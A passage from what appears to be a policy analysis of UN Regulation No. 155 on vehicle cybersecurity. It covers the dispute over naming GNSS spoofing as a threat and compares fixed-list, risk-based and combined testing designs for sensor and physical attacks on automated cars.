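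The screening also seems not to have changed Regulation No. 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists 13 regulations that the forum had amended or was amending for automated driving, and Regulation No. 155 is not among them. In May 2023, the UN's cybersecurity group left AI out of its terms of reference because it had identified no AI-specific work to deliver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* (2023).

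Naming a threat in the list can lead to a dispute over how to defend against it. In May 2022, SAE International asked GRVA to clarify the authentication requirement for satellite navigation (GNSS) messages, which the list gives as an example of what attackers can spoof. SAE accepted that cryptographic authentication could be a good defence, but wanted the example left out until the technology was widely used.

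In January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied that the regulation doesn't mandate any technology. The United States recalled the objections that the method was not yet available and that other technology could perform equally well. SAE agreed that the regulation contained no such mandate, but said the example had already become a requirement for one second-tier supplier.

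GlobalAutoRegs reports that in June 2023 the forum unanimously adopted new explanations and examples for spoofing threats, and that these took effect in January 2024. The regulation still names GNSS messages. SAE's objection is weaker now that Galileo's authentication service is operating, but a rebroadcast signal can still mislead a car that uses the service.

SAE had a point about the mitigation, but the threat itself belongs on the list. Regulators could avoid the same problem with lidar and signs by specifying the result they want instead of a technology. An entry could cover false sensor inputs and altered objects that would not deceive a competent driver, and require the vehicle to continue safely or reach a mitigated risk condition. Manufacturers could then use pulse fingerprinting, a second sensor, a map or another defence, as long as they showed that it worked.

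### Three ways to write the rule

Regulators can prescribe a list of attacks, make manufacturers responsible for finding the relevant ones, or combine a short list with open-ended testing.

| Design | What happens before approval | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The car undergoes prescribed tests for each listed attack | Results are easy to compare | The list becomes outdated, and manufacturers may prepare only for it |
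| Risk-based duty | The manufacturer finds, rates and treats the relevant risks | It can cover new attacks without an amendment | The manufacturer may overlook or underrate an attack |
| Minimum tests with free testing | The car passes a short prescribed set, then independent testers look for other weaknesses | It sets a common minimum and can reveal new attacks | It costs more and depends on the testers' skill |

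China's cybersecurity standard is closest to a fixed list. Such a list gives manufacturers certainty and makes it hard for a lenient authority to approve a car too easily, but it is difficult to keep current. The UN took about 20 months from SAE's first request to bring new wording on spoofing into force, and that wording changed only examples, not test methods. Lidar researchers needed only about two years to overcome pulse fingerprinting. Ordinary driving tests raise a similar question, and the French transport directorate (DGITM, 2025) devotes a chapter to the potential and limitations of finite lists of scenarios.

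Regulation No. 155 mainly imposes a risk-based duty on manufacturers. This suits a technology that changes quickly, and a conscientious manufacturer can do more than any list of attacks would require. It works less well when tests are expensive, because a manufacturer can avoid them by rating the attack's feasibility as low.

A combination is the better design for sensor and physical attacks. The minimum set could contain eight situations: a hidden obstacle, a phantom obstacle, a blinded camera, a hidden sign, a false sign, altered lane markings, a slowly drifting satellite position, and a false V2X warning. Testing each situation with 59 ten-minute runs would take about ten working days, while Italy allows two working days for repeating tests. Validated simulation could replace many of the runs, but the authority would still need considerably more time than it has now.

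The free testing needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Skilled testers with enough time will probably make any car do something wrong, so refusing approval for every successful attack could leave no car approved. The authority could give the testers a fixed number of weeks and refuse approval only if they caused serious harm with an attack that an ordinary criminal could repeat. For less serious findings, the manufacturer would agree on a deadline for fixing them.

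New attacks that testers find could then be added to the minimum set. To keep updates quick, the regulation could name only the eight situations and leave the signal strengths and object types to a separate document with a version date. Authorities could share the restricted details through the UN's DETA database. The legal change could be part of the general update of the threat list that the UN's cybersecurity group invited its participants to consider in September 2026.
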